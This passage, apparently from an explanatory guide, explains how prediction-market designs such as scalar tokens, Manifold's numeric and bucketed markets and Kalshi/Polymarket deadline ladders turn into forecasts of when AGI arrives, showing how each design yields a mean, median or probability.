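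A third token that pays $1 if the event hasn't happened by 2100 would work better. Under the example belief, the long, short and "never" tokens would cost $0.135, $0.765 and $0.10. The price of the "never" token would give the 10% directly, and the ratio of the long price to the long and short prices combined would give a forecast of 2037.9 if the event happens by 2100. Some platforms already have something similar. Seer adds an "invalid" outcome to those the market creator lists. *Augur* (2015), the white paper of one of the first blockchain prediction markets, describes how users declare a market invalid if no listed outcome is correct or the wording is ambiguous. Neither platform designed this for events that might never happen, so a creator would have to state in the resolution criteria that it applies to them.

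If the criteria don't mention the case, traders also have to guess how someone will settle it. Kalshi, a US exchange for event contracts, amended its rules so that it can decide on a fair split between the two sides when missing data or another problem makes the outcome impossible to determine. That is reasonable for a statistic that a government agency fails to publish, but on a market about AGI, the choice between the first and third rows of the table would make a difference of more than six years.

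### Three contracts, three statistics

The forecast is a mean because of how the contract pays out, not because of trading itself. The table lists the three types of contract that Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) distinguish and the terms that someone with the example belief would consider fair for each.

| Contract | What traders move | Fair terms | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all: pays $1 if the event happens by 2033 | the price | $0.50 | a probability, 50% |
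| Index: a long token on 2027–2100 | the price | $0.235 | the mean after clamping, 2044.2 |
| Spread: even-money bet that the event comes before a cutoff | the cutoff | 1 January 2033 | the median, 2033 |

The Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, offered two contracts on the 2016 US presidential election. One was a winner-take-all contract on whether the Democratic candidate would receive most of the votes cast for the two main parties, and the other was an index contract on her share of those votes. When trading closed on 10 November, the average prices were $0.973 for the first and $0.519 for the second, according to Zeitgeist's documentation. The prices were far apart, but both were sensible, since her share was 51.11%. They aren't evidence that the market predicted the result, because trading closed two days after the election.

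Wolfers and Zitzewitz also suggest a way of measuring uncertainty with a second index contract, which pays the square of the first one's payout. On the range to 2100, the example belief values it at $0.158. The standard deviation, a measure of spread around the mean, follows from the two prices:

√(0.158 − 0.235²) = 0.32, or about 23 years

The trader who is certain of 2044 has a standard deviation of zero, so she disagrees with the holder of the example belief about this second price. Two numbers still can't show that the distribution is lopsided, and few traders would want to bet on the square of a date.

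So far, we have assumed that all traders share one belief. When they disagree, the market's forecast depends on how their money combines. The paper warns that the market's median expectation is not the same as the median of its participants' expectations, and the same applies to the mean.

### Whose mean is it?

Charles Manski's argument in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, that a price can be far from the average belief, was about yes/no contracts. It works for scalar tokens too, because a risk-neutral trader looks only at the expected payout. Suppose all traders have equal budgets and fixed beliefs:

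1. A trader spends her whole budget on long tokens if her expected payout is above the price p, and on short tokens if it is below.
2. If a share s of the money goes into long tokens, each dollar of the total buys s/p long tokens and (1 − s)/(1 − p) short tokens.
3. Every long token comes with a short one, so the two numbers must be equal. This happens only when s = p.

The price therefore equals the share of traders whose expected payout is above it. A price of 0.235 on the range to 2100 would mean that 23.5% of traders have a mean date later than 2044.2. The price doesn't depend on how much later their dates are. If 70% of traders expect 2031 and the other 30% expect 2060, the price is 0.30 and the implied date is 2048.9, although the average of all the traders' dates is 2039.7. The price would still be 0.30 if the second group expected 2080 instead.

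Manski proved that at a price of p, the mean belief can lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p². In October 2002, a contract on the removal of Saddam Hussein by June 2003 traded at $0.75, so the mean belief could have been anywhere from 56% to 94%. For the two markets on the example belief, the bounds are 2031 and 2042 when the range ends in 2050, and 2031 and 2057 when it ends in 2100. The result still holds if traders shift their beliefs part of the way towards the price.

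Manski's result depends heavily on his assumption that people bet everything they have on the slightest edge. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replaced it with several kinds of risk aversion in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*. If traders have logarithmic utility, which leads to the Kelly bets described in the first section, and wealth is unrelated to belief, the price equals the mean belief exactly. With other common assumptions and beliefs spread evenly over ten percentage points, the price was typically within one percentage point of the mean. Manski's case consistently gave the largest errors. Steven Gjerstad derived related results, as did Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen.

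They also tested the theory on the 2004 US presidential election. On the eve of the vote, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election stood at $0.55, while 62% of people in polls thought he was likelier to win than John Kerry. For every combination of assumptions they tried, the beliefs that fitted both numbers had a mean close to 55%. They acknowledged that this was an easy test, because their theory predicts the smallest errors at prices near $0.50.

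The reply is convincing for elections, where most people's probabilities are fairly close together. It is weaker for AGI dates because the gap between price and mean belief grows as traders disagree more, and AGI forecasters disagree by decades.

Scalar tokens add a complication that yes/no contracts don't have. On a yes/no contract, a trader's probability determines both her expected payout and her risk. On a scalar contract, two traders can expect the same payout and face very different risks. For small disagreements, a trader with logarithmic utility buys approximately

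tokens = wealth × (expected payout − price) / variance of the payout

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. Confident traders therefore count for more, even if they aren't richer. Suppose the holder of the example belief, with a standard deviation of 23 years, trades on the range to 2100 against an equally wealthy trader whose distribution has a mean of 2050 and a standard deviation of 10 years. The plain average of their means is 2047, but the price settles at a level that implies about 2049. A linear pool would give both forecasters equal weight. Whether the market's weighting is an improvement depends on whether confident people know more about the subject, which nobody can check for AGI until it arrives.

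Manski thought that asking people for probabilities, and rewarding them according to proper scoring rules, might be better than inferring their beliefs from prices. Unlike a single price, a survey also shows how much people disagree.

### From vote shares to conditional tokens

The Iowa exchange began trading contracts like these in 1988. The first paid 2.5 cents for each percentage point of the popular vote won by George H. W. Bush, Michael Dukakis or others. Over four presidential elections, Iowa's prices in the final week missed the two main parties' vote shares by about 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.1 for the final Gallup poll, as Wolfers and Zitzewitz reported in 2004. This is good evidence that index contracts can forecast a quantity. But unlike the date of AGI, a vote share has a narrow distribution whose mean and median nearly coincide, and it is certain to be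 announced at a known time.

Blockchain platforms revived the design. Gnosis built it into an early contract with a lower bound, an upper bound and outcomes named LONG and SHORT, as documented in Gnosis' *ScalarEvent*. Its later system, the Conditional Token Framework, can split collateral into tokens for any kind of outcome, including long and short tokens that share the payout. Gnosis wanted tokens that depend on several events at once, and Gnosis' *Motivation* mentions that such markets could reveal conditional expected values. For instance, one could compare the expected date of AGI if a certain law passes with the expected date if it doesn't. Zeitgeist put scalar markets on its own blockchain, and Seer offers markets that combine several numeric outcomes.

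Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark surveyed more than a hundred projects in *SoK* and concluded that scalar markets "are not frequently used", although Augur and the Gnosis framework on which Polymarket runs both support them. For a quantity, Polymarket instead lists a set of ranges, with one yes/no market for each. Kalshi also normally pays $1 per contract to the holder on the correct side.

Rahman and colleagues say that Polymarket's choice avoids a less scrutinized part of the Gnosis code, lets the website look the same for every market, and may avoid disputes about whether the final figure was off by a tenth of a point. Fook, an engineer writing for a company that sells blockchain data services, adds that traders find it harder to reason about ranges and distributions than to buy a yes or a no. He offers no data for this, but the Tesla example suggests that even a platform can wrongly explain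 what a price means.

Ranges have their own drawbacks. In the survey's example, Alice correctly estimates that a candidate will win 49 to 51% of the vote, but the market's ranges meet at 50%. She has to buy both, knowing that one will lose. Prices can also jump when the crowd's estimate crosses a boundary. A scalar market would remove the boundary but wouldn't necessarily earn Alice more. On a scale of 0 to 100%, if other traders expect 48% on average, she pays $0.48 for a long token worth about $0.50, a gain of about 4%. If tokens for the two ranges cost $0.40 each, she pays $0.80 for both and receives $1, a gain of 25%. If the other traders already expect 50% on average but are very unsure, she can't profit from her precise estimate in the scalar market.

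Regulation doesn't seem to be the main obstacle in the United States. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, a March 2026 law firm guide, treats contracts with binary and variable payouts as two forms of the same product, and notes that some exchanges have disclosed plans for each. Its hypothetical variable contract pays the buyer a percentage of $1 equal to the percentage of January days on which New York gets at least an inch of snow. If that happened on seven of the 31 days, the buyer would receive $0.23 and the seller $0.77.

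Public volume figures for scalar tokens are scarce, and the closest large market is in stock options. In a vertical spread, a trader buys an option at one price level and sells another at a higher level. If the levels are 700 and 701 on a share index, the spread pays nothing below 700, the full amount above 701 and a proportional part in between, like a long token with those bounds. According to LiquidityFinder, traders exchanged nearly 580,000 contracts a day in 2025 in S&P 500 spreads that expired the same day. Traders evidently don't mind partial payouts as such, though most of these people already traded options, and they learned the result within hours.

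In March 2026, Cboe, the exchange group that lists those options, announced prediction contracts that work on the same principle. They pay $0, $100 or, if the index closes within a "payout zone", an amount in between. However, The Block's *Cboe launches prediction market suite with binary option contracts on S&P 500* reports that the suite opened with plain yes/no contracts. To provide the partial payout, Cboe's *XSP Binary Options and Quoted XSP Vertical Spreads Integration Guide* proposes that brokers display spreads one index point wide next to the yes/no contracts.

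With bounds that close together, a scalar contract is almost a yes/no contract. Under the example belief, a long token on the range from 2033 to 2034 is worth $0.486, which is also the probability that the event hasn't happened by the middle of 2033. The price is close to a probability because the range hardly distorts it. But each narrow contract covers only one point on the curve, so a market would need many of them to show the whole distribution.

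## Number and date markets on Manifold

On Manifold, anyone can create a prediction market, and people bet on it with play money called mana. For numbers and dates, Manifold has used designs with a single price for the whole range and designs with separate prices for parts of it. The example belief has a median of 2033, but the displayed date could fall anywhere from mid-2033 to the 2050s, depending on the design and the market creator's choices.

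Before Manifold had a format for numbers, people used ordinary yes/no markets, which a creator could settle at a percentage. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* mentions one about which day in February US Covid deaths would peak. If the creator settles such a market at 30%, a yes share pays 0.30 mana and a no share pays 0.70. The shares work like the long and short tokens of a scalar market, with the creator as the oracle.

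### Bell-curve bets

*Numeric range markets!!* (Grugett and mantikoros, 2022) added the first dedicated format for numeric markets to the site's code on 19 May. As Manifold described it, a trader entered her best guess, and the software spread her bet over 100 buckets in a normal curve around it. On a range from 2027 to 2100, each bucket would cover nearly nine months. The developers changed the number of buckets several times during development, and the last change in their log set it to 200. They also narrowed the curve at least twice.

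A trader seems to have had no control over the curve's width. To express the example belief, she would have needed several bets, perhaps one near 2030, one in the 2040s and one at the top of the range for "later or never".

The payouts followed a parimutuel rule, under which all stakes go into one pool and the holders of winning shares divide it. Manifold's *Technical Overview* gives the formulas for a market with y yes shares and n no shares:

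probability of yes = y² / (y² + n²)

total staked = √(y² + n²)

With many buckets, the sums presumably run over all of them instead of two outcomes.

Suppose there are 30 yes shares and 40 no shares, so the pool holds 50 mana and the probability of yes is 36%. Ann bets 8 mana on yes. The pool grows to 58 mana and the number of yes shares to 42, so she gets 12 shares and the probability rises to 52%. If betting stops there and yes wins, she receives 12/42 of the pool, or 16.6 mana. But if Bob then bets 27 mana on yes, the pool grows to 85 mana and the number of yes shares to 75, and Ann's payout for a yes win falls to 13.6 mana. If Bob instead bets 12 mana on no, her payout rises to 20 mana.

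Ann therefore can't know when she bets how much she will win. The rule also rewards waiting. If Bob bets his 27 mana after learning that yes is right, he receives 37.4 mana, and part of his profit comes from Ann. Manifold told creators of markets with this rule to stop trading before the answer could become known. That is easy for a count published on a fixed day. But AGI could arrive in any year, so the creator of a market on its arrival would have to stop trading at the start or accept that the first people to hear the news would take money from the early forecasters.

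The developers mentioned an expected value for these markets in their log, so the headline figure was probably the mean implied by the bucket probabilities. Manifold soon withdrew the format, listing it in an early user guide as "retracted whilst we make improvements" and noting that some old markets were still around.

### One price displayed as a number

Yes/no markets had already moved to a fixed payout on 15 March 2022, and Manifold's next design for numbers reused them. Manifold (2022) added the pseudo-numeric market to its code on 2 July, six weeks after the first format. It has a single yes/no price, which the site converts to a number and displays as an "estimated value". The API documentation by Manifold gives the linear conversion:

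number = min + (max − min) × price

When the answer is known, the creator enters it, and the same formula in reverse gives the payout of a yes share. This is the linear scalar market described in the previous section, so on a range from 2027 to 2100 the example belief would produce a price of 0.235 and a displayed date of 2044.2.

A trader buys yes shares (displayed as betting on a higher number) or no shares from an automated market maker that holds a pool of both. Manifold's *Maniswap* explains the simplest version, which keeps the product of the two amounts constant:

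1. The pool holds 3 yes shares and 2 no shares, so the product is 6 and the price of yes is 2/(3 + 2) = 0.40.
2. A trader spends 1 mana on yes. The program turns it into one share of each kind and adds both to the pool, which now has 4 and 3.
3. To bring the product back to 6, the program removes 2 yes shares and gives them to her.
4. The pool holds 2 yes shares and 3 no shares, and the price is 0.60.

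Manifold's actual rule adds a weight w, which the creator sets through the market's opening price:

yes^w × no^(1−w) = constant

price = w × no / (w × no + (1 − w) × yes)

The second formula follows from the first and matches a record in the API documentation. In that record, a market on Tesla's share price ended with 1,043,748 yes shares and 11,520 no shares in its pool and a weight of 0.478. The formula gives a price of 1.0%, which is the record's final probability.

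Each yes share pays a fixed amount for a given outcome, whatever later traders do, so the market can stay open until the event happens. Manifold considered this design before adopting it and identified its main drawback, which is that traders with precise knowledge earn little from it. Suppose a market with a range of 1 to 365 is about which day of the year Alex will visit his tenth state. The price implies day 100, but a trader is certain it will be day 150. She can buy yes shares at 0.27 that will pay 0.41, a gain of about 50%. Part of what she pays is for higher payouts on later days, such as day 160 or day 365, which she knows she will never collect. If she could bet only on day 150, at a price of 0.01, she would get back a hundred times her stake.

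### The logarithmic scale

The creator of a pseudo-numeric market can choose a logarithmic scale instead. The API documentation gives the price that corresponds to each value:

price = log(value − min + 1) / log(max − min + 1)

This is the formula for Metaculus' logarithmic axis with the zero point fixed one unit below the lower bound, whereas Metaculus lets the question writer set that point. For a range of 2027 to 2100, measured in years, a yes share pays ln(1 + years after 2027) / ln 74.

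| Arrival (1 January) | Payout, linear | Payout, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 2033 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| 2050 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| 2100 or later | 1 | 1 |

The fair price is the average of these payouts, weighted by probability. The next table works it out for the example belief.

| Arrival | Probability | Average of ln(1 + years) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 30% | 0.85 | 0.25 |
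| 2030–2033 | 20% | 1.69 | 0.34 |
| 2033–2040 | 20% | 2.33 | 0.47 |
| 2040–2050 | 10% | 2.93 | 0.29 |
| 2050–2100 | 10% | 3.84 | 0.38 |
| Later or never | 10% | 4.30 | 0.43 |
| **Total** | | | **2.17** |

Dividing 2.17 by ln 74 (4.30) gives a price of 0.50. To convert the price back to a date, Manifold raises 74 to that power, which gives 8.7, and displays 2027 + 8.7 − 1 = 2034.7. The result is a geometric mean, which late dates influence much less than they influence an ordinary mean. The last 10% of probability supplies 43% of the total on the linear scale but only 20% on the log scale.

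The upper bound also matters less. When the range ends in 2150, the table again assumes that the last 10% lies after 2150 or on "never".

| Upper bound | Displayed date, linear | Displayed date, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 2036.7 | 2033.3 |
| 2100 | 2044.2 | 2034.7 |
| 2150 | 2049.2 | 2035.2 |

The length of time that the "+ 1" in the formula stands for depends on the unit. Manifold suggested date questions of the form "how many days until X happens?" If the creator counts days from 1 January 2027 instead of years, the "+ 1" stands for one day, and the first weeks take up far more of the scale. The same belief then produces a price of 0.76 and a date of mid-2033, more than a year earlier than if the creator had counted in years. A reader who sees only the displayed date can't tell which unit the creator used.

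The logarithmic scale gives a date close to the median of this belief because the belief is lopsided in the way the scale corrects for, but it would not do so for every belief. As on the linear scale, the price is also consistent with a trader who is certain of a single date, here September 2034.

The scale also changes how far a bet moves the date. According to the API documentation, creating a pseudo-numeric market costs 250 mana, all of which goes into the pool. If the market opens at the example belief's fair price with 250 shares of each kind, a bet of 25 mana on a later date moves the logarithmic market by two years, from 2034.7 to 2036.7, and the linear market by almost six, from 2044.2 to 2050.0. A new user who bet her free 1,000 mana on a later date in the logarithmic market would move the date to about 2089, at least until someone bet against her.

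Manifold advised creators to keep the range small and to set a reasonable maximum, with a note that anything higher settles at the maximum. This distorts the forecast little when extreme values are very unlikely. In a market on the date of AGI, a lower maximum makes the displayed date fluctuate less but also makes it earlier.

### Linked buckets

The newer format gives each part of the range its own yes/no market. In the market for 2030 to 2034, a yes share pays 1 mana if the event happens in those years, and a no share pays 1 mana if it doesn't. Traders can therefore bet on the part of the range they know something about, which the trader with day 150 in mind could not do.

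Exactly one bucket can win, so the prices should add up to 100%, and Manifold's software enforces this with automatic trades. For example, the four ranges from the section on Good Judgment Open could have prices of 10% (before 2028), 20% (2028–2029), 25.7% (2030–2034) and 44.3% (2035 or later). A trader who wants 2028–2029 can buy a yes share for 0.20 mana, or buy a no share in each of the other three buckets for 0.90 + 0.743 + 0.557 = 2.20 mana. Those three no shares pay 3 mana if the event happens in 2028–2029 and 2 mana otherwise, the same as 2 mana in cash plus one yes share. Subtracting the 2 mana leaves a cost of 0.20 for the yes share, the same as buying it directly.

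If many people buy the yes share directly, its price rises and the route through the other buckets becomes cheaper. The software then uses that route as well, which lowers the other prices until the total is back at 100%. The API documentation describes a bet of 100 mana spread over three answers, each priced at 25.7%. The trader received 125.9 shares of each answer, including 15.6 from the automatic trades at no extra charge, and each price rose to 27.2%. She gets 125.9 mana if any of the three answers is right.

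Manifold had also considered one pool for all outcomes, with a constant product A × B × C × D. When a trader bought B, the program would convert her mana into one share of each outcome, then swap her A, C and D shares for more of B. A developer who commented on the LessWrong post *designing prediction markets* first chose this approach for a personal project, ran into problems, and concluded that Manifold's linked yes/no markets were better in every respect. That is one person's experience, but it fits with Manifold's choice.

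The creator of a linked market can settle it on one bucket or split the payout between several, as long as the weights add up to 100%. One question on Manifold used a split payout to approximate the number of markets people would create on the site in 2024. Each answer was double the last, from 1,000 to 512,000, and the creator promised to interpolate between the two nearest answers. The creator settled it at 67% for 64,000 and 33% for 32,000, which implies about 53,000 markets. A yes share in the 64,000 answer paid 0.67 mana.

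### Dates of the changes and formats available now

The linked answers date from 14 June 2023, according to the terms of a user's question on Manifold. The terms call them "new-style" multiple choice, where people can bet no and place limit orders. The bucketed number format came later and went through several versions. In a question on Manifold (2024), opened on 29 March, people bet on how many more times the site would release numeric markets before keeping them. One commenter thought the format was already on about its fourth version. According to the creator's updates, Manifold then removed numeric markets for several days, brought them back, renamed them "Numeric (Experimental)" and raised the cost of creating one to 1,000 mana.

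The launch date of the current version is less certain. Exceeds AI (2026), a machine-written summary of one developer's code changes, mentions improvements to a "multi-numeric" format in March 2025 and a fix to the page for creating numeric markets in October 2025. In April 2026, Manifold's FAQ listed yes/no, multiple choice and numeric markets, along with polls and bounty questions. It described the numeric type as "Predict a number within a range", which could mean either a market with a single price or one divided into buckets. Programs can still use the API to create pseudo-numeric markets for 250 mana, or multiple-choice markets for 25 mana per answer.

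Neither list mentions a separate date format. In early 2024, a user wrote on Manifold that the best way to ask about dates was a multiple-choice question with cumulative answers, such as "before 2026" and "before 2027". Manifold treated these answers as independent, so with few bets, "before 2026" could have a higher price than "before 2027". The user proposed a format that would prevent this by passing part of a bet on to other answers. If the prices for three successive years were 20%, 25% and 30%, a bet that would have pushed the second to 35% would instead raise both the second and the third to 32%. At the time, traders put the chance of such a format by the end of 2024 at 66%. The answer for the second quarter had already settled as no, so the format had not arrived by the end of June.

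### The mean on display

If Manifold's headline for a bucketed market is the expected value, as it apparently was with the bell-curve format, the natural calculation multiplies each bucket's price by the bucket's midpoint and adds up the results:

displayed mean = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + p_N m_N

The last bucket of a date question has no upper end, so someone has to choose a date to represent it. For the five buckets in the table, the example probabilities are 30% for "before 2030", 25.7% for "2030–2034", 24.3% for "2035–2049", 10% for "2050–2099" and 10% for "2100 or later".

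| How "2100 or later" counts | Displayed mean |
|---|---|
| Left out, with the other prices scaled up | 2038.6 |
| As 2100 | 2044.7 |
| As 2125, the middle of another 50-year bucket | 2047.2 |
| As 2200 | 2054.7 |

The median, interpolated as for Good Judgment Open's ranges, is 2033.9 in every row.

Using bucket midpoints adds a smaller error, because the example belief puts more probability in the early part of most buckets. If the creator merged the first three buckets into "before 2050", the merged bucket's midpoint would be mid-2038, although half of the whole distribution lies before 2033. The displayed mean would then rise from 2044.7 to 2048.3, with "2100 or later" counted as 2100. Narrow buckets for the near years remove most of this error.

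Before the market-count question settled, the 64,000 answer stood at 50% and contained the median, while the price-weighted mean of the named answers was about 101,000, nearly twice the final count of about 53,000. The two highest answers, 256,000 and 512,000, had only 11% of the probability but supplied 40% of the mean. The mean was too high mainly because nobody had bothered to remove a few percentage points from the highest answers, though one question can't show that medians are generally more accurate.

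Traders may not realise which statistic they are looking at. The user who asked for a date format wanted a market that predicts the whole distribution, "not just the median prediction", and thought numeric markets didn't do this. The user seems to have read the displayed number as a median, which would be an error of 11 years on a linear pseudo-numeric market with the example belief.

### Why tail buckets go stale

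In the market-count question, the answers for 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 were all priced at 0.7%. Five different outcomes are unlikely to be equally probable. The answers probably started at the same price and fell together through the automatic trades, without anyone betting on them individually. In the question about when Manifold would let creators settle some answers early, date ranges that had already passed were still priced at 0.1% to 0.4%.

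Traders earn very little by correcting such a price. Suppose a bucket's pool started with 25 yes shares and 25 no shares at a price of 50%, and the price has drifted to 0.7% when it should be 0.1%. Leaving aside the automatic trades, a trader would need to spend 492 mana on no shares to correct it. If the bet wins, she makes 1.3 mana, a return of less than 0.3%. By contrast, 2.3 mana would move the price in the same pool from 20% to 26%.

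Limit orders, which wait for another trader at a chosen price, normally help someone bet a lot without moving the market. But Manifold accepts them only at whole percentages from 1% to 99%, so a trader can't offer to sell a bucket at 0.3%.

The automatic trades don't fix the tails either. They must buy the same number of NO shares in each of the other buckets, and the same purchase moves a low price proportionally less than a mid-range one. With equal pools, trades that cut a 25% bucket by a tenth, to 22.5%, cut a 1% bucket by only 3%. If traders learn that AGI is more likely in 2030–2034 but nothing about how the other dates compare, all the other buckets should shrink in the same proportion. Instead, the tails shrink too little, so they take up a growing share of the remaining probability.

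Finer buckets make this worse. To cover 2027 to 2100 year by year, a creator would need 74 buckets, including one for "2100 or later", which would cost 1,850 mana at the API's price. The example belief gives each year from 2050 to 2099 a probability of 0.2%. If those 50 buckets were all stuck at 0.7%, as the low answers were in the market-count question, they would total 35% instead of 10%. After the other prices fell to keep the total at 100%, the median would move from 2033 to late 2039, and the mean from 2044.2 to 2052.7. A creator who wants a detailed distribution therefore does better with narrow buckets for the near years and a few wide ones for later decades, even though the wide ones make the midpoints cruder.

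### Play money and loans over many years

A market on AGI may stay open for decades, and traders have to leave their stakes in it or sell. With real money, they would give up interest. Traders can't convert mana to cash, so they lose no interest, but they could still use the mana on other questions. A trader who thinks a yes share priced at 0.45 is worth 0.50 expects to gain 11% by the time the market settles, but a question that closes next week might offer as much.

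Manifold's loans free up mana that a long market would otherwise tie up. According to the FAQ, users can claim an interest-free loan every day, worth 1% to 3% of the value of their positions depending on their membership tier. The site deducts the loan when the market settles or the user sells. If a position keeps its value, a user who claims 1% of it every day could borrow back her whole stake in a little over three months and bet it elsewhere.

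Loans on any one market can't exceed 5% of a user's equity, which is the value of her positions minus her loans. With an equity of 20,000 mana, she can borrow up to 1,000 against an AGI market, and anything she stakes beyond that stays locked in. Loans therefore let many people hold small positions on a distant date without tying up much mana, but they do much less for a confident trader who wants a large one. The market also needs more than ten traders, so obscure date questions don't qualify for loans.

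Paying members can borrow more through margin loans at 0.03% interest a day, or about 11% a year. That may be worthwhile for a bet on next month's news, but for the trader who wanted to correct the stale tail bucket, interest on 492 mana would use up her 1.3 mana profit in nine days.

Manifold argues that play money can work because traders compete for status, citing its own calibration record and internal prediction markets at companies such as Google. Status may even suit long-term questions, since a trader can show a profit as soon as the price moves her way. But this rewards her for predicting what other traders will think next year, and if nobody expects to see the market settled, she has little other reason to care about an outcome in the 2070s.

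Creators settle their own markets, so Manifold has to find someone else to settle a market that runs to 2100. Moderators overturn a creator's decision only in exceptional cases. Early on, creators could cancel a market and return everyone's mana, but according to the current FAQ, only moderators and staff can do this now, and creators shouldn't count on it. A creator therefore can't promise refunds if AGI never comes, and the market has to settle at its upper bound or in its last bucket.

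## Reading a date distribution from a ladder of yes/no contracts

Kalshi and Polymarket split a date forecast into several yes/no contracts on the same event, each paying $1 if the event happens before its own deadline, so they don't need a rule for what "never" pays. The contracts form a ladder, and the price of each rung gives one point on the market's CDF.

Suppose that on 1 January 2027, contracts with deadlines of 1 January 2028, 2029 and 2030 trade at 10, 20 and 30 cents, the fair prices under the example belief. The difference between neighbouring prices is the probability that the event happens between those deadlines, here 10% for 2028 and 10% for 2029. To bet on 2029 alone, a trader can buy a yes share for the 2030 deadline and a no share for the 2029 deadline, for $0.30 + $0.80 = $1.10 together. The pair pays $2 if the event happens in 2029 and $1 otherwise, so she risks only $0.10.

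Kalshi's ladders on quantities instead use contracts that pay if the value ends up above a threshold, so the price is 1 minus the CDF. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board staff working paper, gives an example from July 2025. The contract that would pay if the Federal Reserve's target interest rate was above 4% after its December meeting had last traded at $0.40, and the contract for above 4.25% at $0.22. The difference implies an 18% chance that the upper end of the target range would be exactly 4.25%, since the Fed moves in quarter points.

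Turning a whole ladder into a distribution takes up to five steps:

1. Choose a price for each contract.
2. Correct any price that falls where it should rise.
3. If the contracts cover separate ranges instead of deadlines, rescale their prices to add up to $1.
4. Fill in the curve between the deadlines.
5. Extend the curve beyond the last deadline.

### Choosing the prices

An exchange shows the highest price any buyer offers (the bid) and the lowest any seller will accept (the ask). The natural price to use is the midpoint, which stays current even when nobody trades. If the bid is 9 cents and the ask is 13, the midpoint is 11.

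Midpoints work badly when the gap between bid and ask is wide. With a bid of 1 cent and an ask of 15, the midpoint is 8 cents, although no one may think the contract is worth that. When Diercks and colleagues forecast the Fed's rate from both midpoints and last trades, the midpoint forecasts had much larger error spikes, most likely because of wide gaps on unlikely outcomes. They therefore use the last trade and, on days without one, carry an earlier price forward. Swanson, Wang and Wu (2025), in *The Effects of Monetary Policy on Macroeconomic Expectations*, do the same with Kalshi's contracts on economic statistics.

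For dates, an old trade goes out of date even without news, just as an old forecast on Metaculus does. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) derives how the price of a deadline contract should decay:

fair price at time t = (F(deadline) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

where F is the CDF that traders held at the start. Under the example belief, the 2030 contract should fall from 30 cents to 22 over the first year, but if nobody trades it, its last price is still 30. A forecast of the next inflation figure has no such built-in drift, so a stale price does less harm there.

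Fan and colleagues, who studied Polymarket's deadline ladders on geopolitical events, deal with this by using only contracts that traded in the previous three days. For a slow-moving date question, it seems sensible to use the midpoint when the bid-ask gap is a few cents, use a recent trade when the gap is wider, and leave out contracts that have a wide gap and no recent trade.

### Rescaling ranges and filling the gaps

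When contracts cover separate date ranges, their prices need rescaling, because exactly one range will pay and the probabilities must add up to 100%. Say the four ranges used earlier for Good Judgment Open trade at 11 cents (before 2028), 21 (2028–2029), 27 (2030–2034) and 45 (2035 or later), which add up to $1.04. Dividing each price by 1.04 gives probabilities of 10.6%, 20.2%, 26.0% and 43.3%. A ladder of deadlines needs no rescaling, because whatever the last price doesn't cover belongs to "later or never".

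This assumes that every price is too high by the same proportion. If the extra four cents came from using ask prices with similar bid-ask spreads, taking one cent off each price would be better, which gives 10%, 20%, 26% and 44%. The two methods hardly differ here, but they can differ a lot for a range that trades at 2 cents.

Between two deadlines, the simplest method is a straight line. Fan and colleagues instead assume a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of the event happening on the next day, given that it hasn't happened yet, stays the same from one deadline to the next. If S is the probability that the event has not happened, then between deadlines d₁ and d₂

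S(t) = S(d₁) × (S(d₂) / S(d₁))^((t − d₁)/(d₂ − d₁))

For the middle of 2029, the straight line gives 25.0% and the constant hazard gives 25.2%. The choice of method matters more when the rungs are far apart. With only two contracts, 2030 at 30 cents and 2040 at 70 cents, the straight line would put the median at 2035.0 and the constant hazard would put it at 2034.0. The median of the example belief is 2033.0, so interpolation can be off by one or two years even when there are contracts on both sides of the median.

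### Past the last deadline

In the three-rung ladder, the last contract is priced at 30 cents, so the median lies after that contract's date. If we continue the straight line at ten percentage points a year, the median is 2032.0. If we instead assume a constant yearly hazard from 2027, a 30% chance over three years means a hazard of about 11.2% a year, which puts the median at 2032.8.

The ladder shows only that 70% of the probability lies after the start of 2030, so its prices don't support either date. The median could fall in the spring of 2030, or there could be no median. This ladder has no 2035 contract, but the table adds two more assumptions and the price that each would imply for one.

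| Assumption | Median | 75% quantile | Fair price of a 2035 contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2032.0 | 2034.5 | $0.80 |
| Steadily changing hazard (Weibull) | 2032.5 | 2037.2 | $0.65 |
| Constant yearly hazard | 2032.8 | 2038.7 | $0.61 |
| 50% chance of never, constant hazard otherwise | none | none | $0.44 |
| Example belief | 2033.0 | 2045.0 | $0.56 |

The Weibull curve lets the hazard rise or fall steadily over time. When the curve is fitted to the 2028 and 2030 prices, the hazard rises slightly. The fourth row assumes that the event has an even chance of never happening and that, if it is going to happen, the yearly hazard is 24%. The three contracts would then be worth 12.0, 21.1 and 28.1 cents, each within two cents of the ladder's price. *Do Prediction Markets Forecast Cryptocurrency Volatility?* (Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) estimates that the gap between bid and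 ask on Kalshi's economic contracts is about two cents near a price of 50 cents and five cents at the extremes. Ordinary errors in the three prices could therefore determine whether the fitted distribution has a median in 2032 or never reaches 50%.

One contract for 2035 would settle most of this, since its fair price ranges from 44 to 80 cents across the table. A few more contracts for dates before 2030 would hardly help.

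The constant hazard is the strongest candidate for a default. *ForesightFlow* (2026), which models deadline markets, adopts it because it needs only one parameter and assumes no special knowledge of the timing. Fan and colleagues also found some evidence for it, since a Weibull curve fitted to other conflicts predicted the dates of events less accurately. But their ladders concern events like strikes and ceasefires, with deadlines mostly days or months away, so the result is only weak evidence about a hazard that may change over decades.

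The constant hazard also gets the tail wrong, leaving about 0.02% probability after 2100, compared with 10% in the example belief. If a published forecast takes its median from a ladder like this one, its upper quantiles come almost entirely from the analyst's choice of formula.

Another option is to report only the median conditional on the event happening before the last deadline. For the three prices, that is mid-2028, when the CDF reaches 15%, half of the 30% it reaches at the last deadline. This date does come from the market, but it is four and a half years earlier than the unconditional median.

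### When one price is out of order

Suppose the 2029 contract trades at 34 cents while the others stay at 10 and 30. An event that happens before 2029 has also happened before 2030, so the 2030 contract can't be worth less than the 2029 one. Yet subtracting the prices would give the event a −4% probability of happening during 2029.

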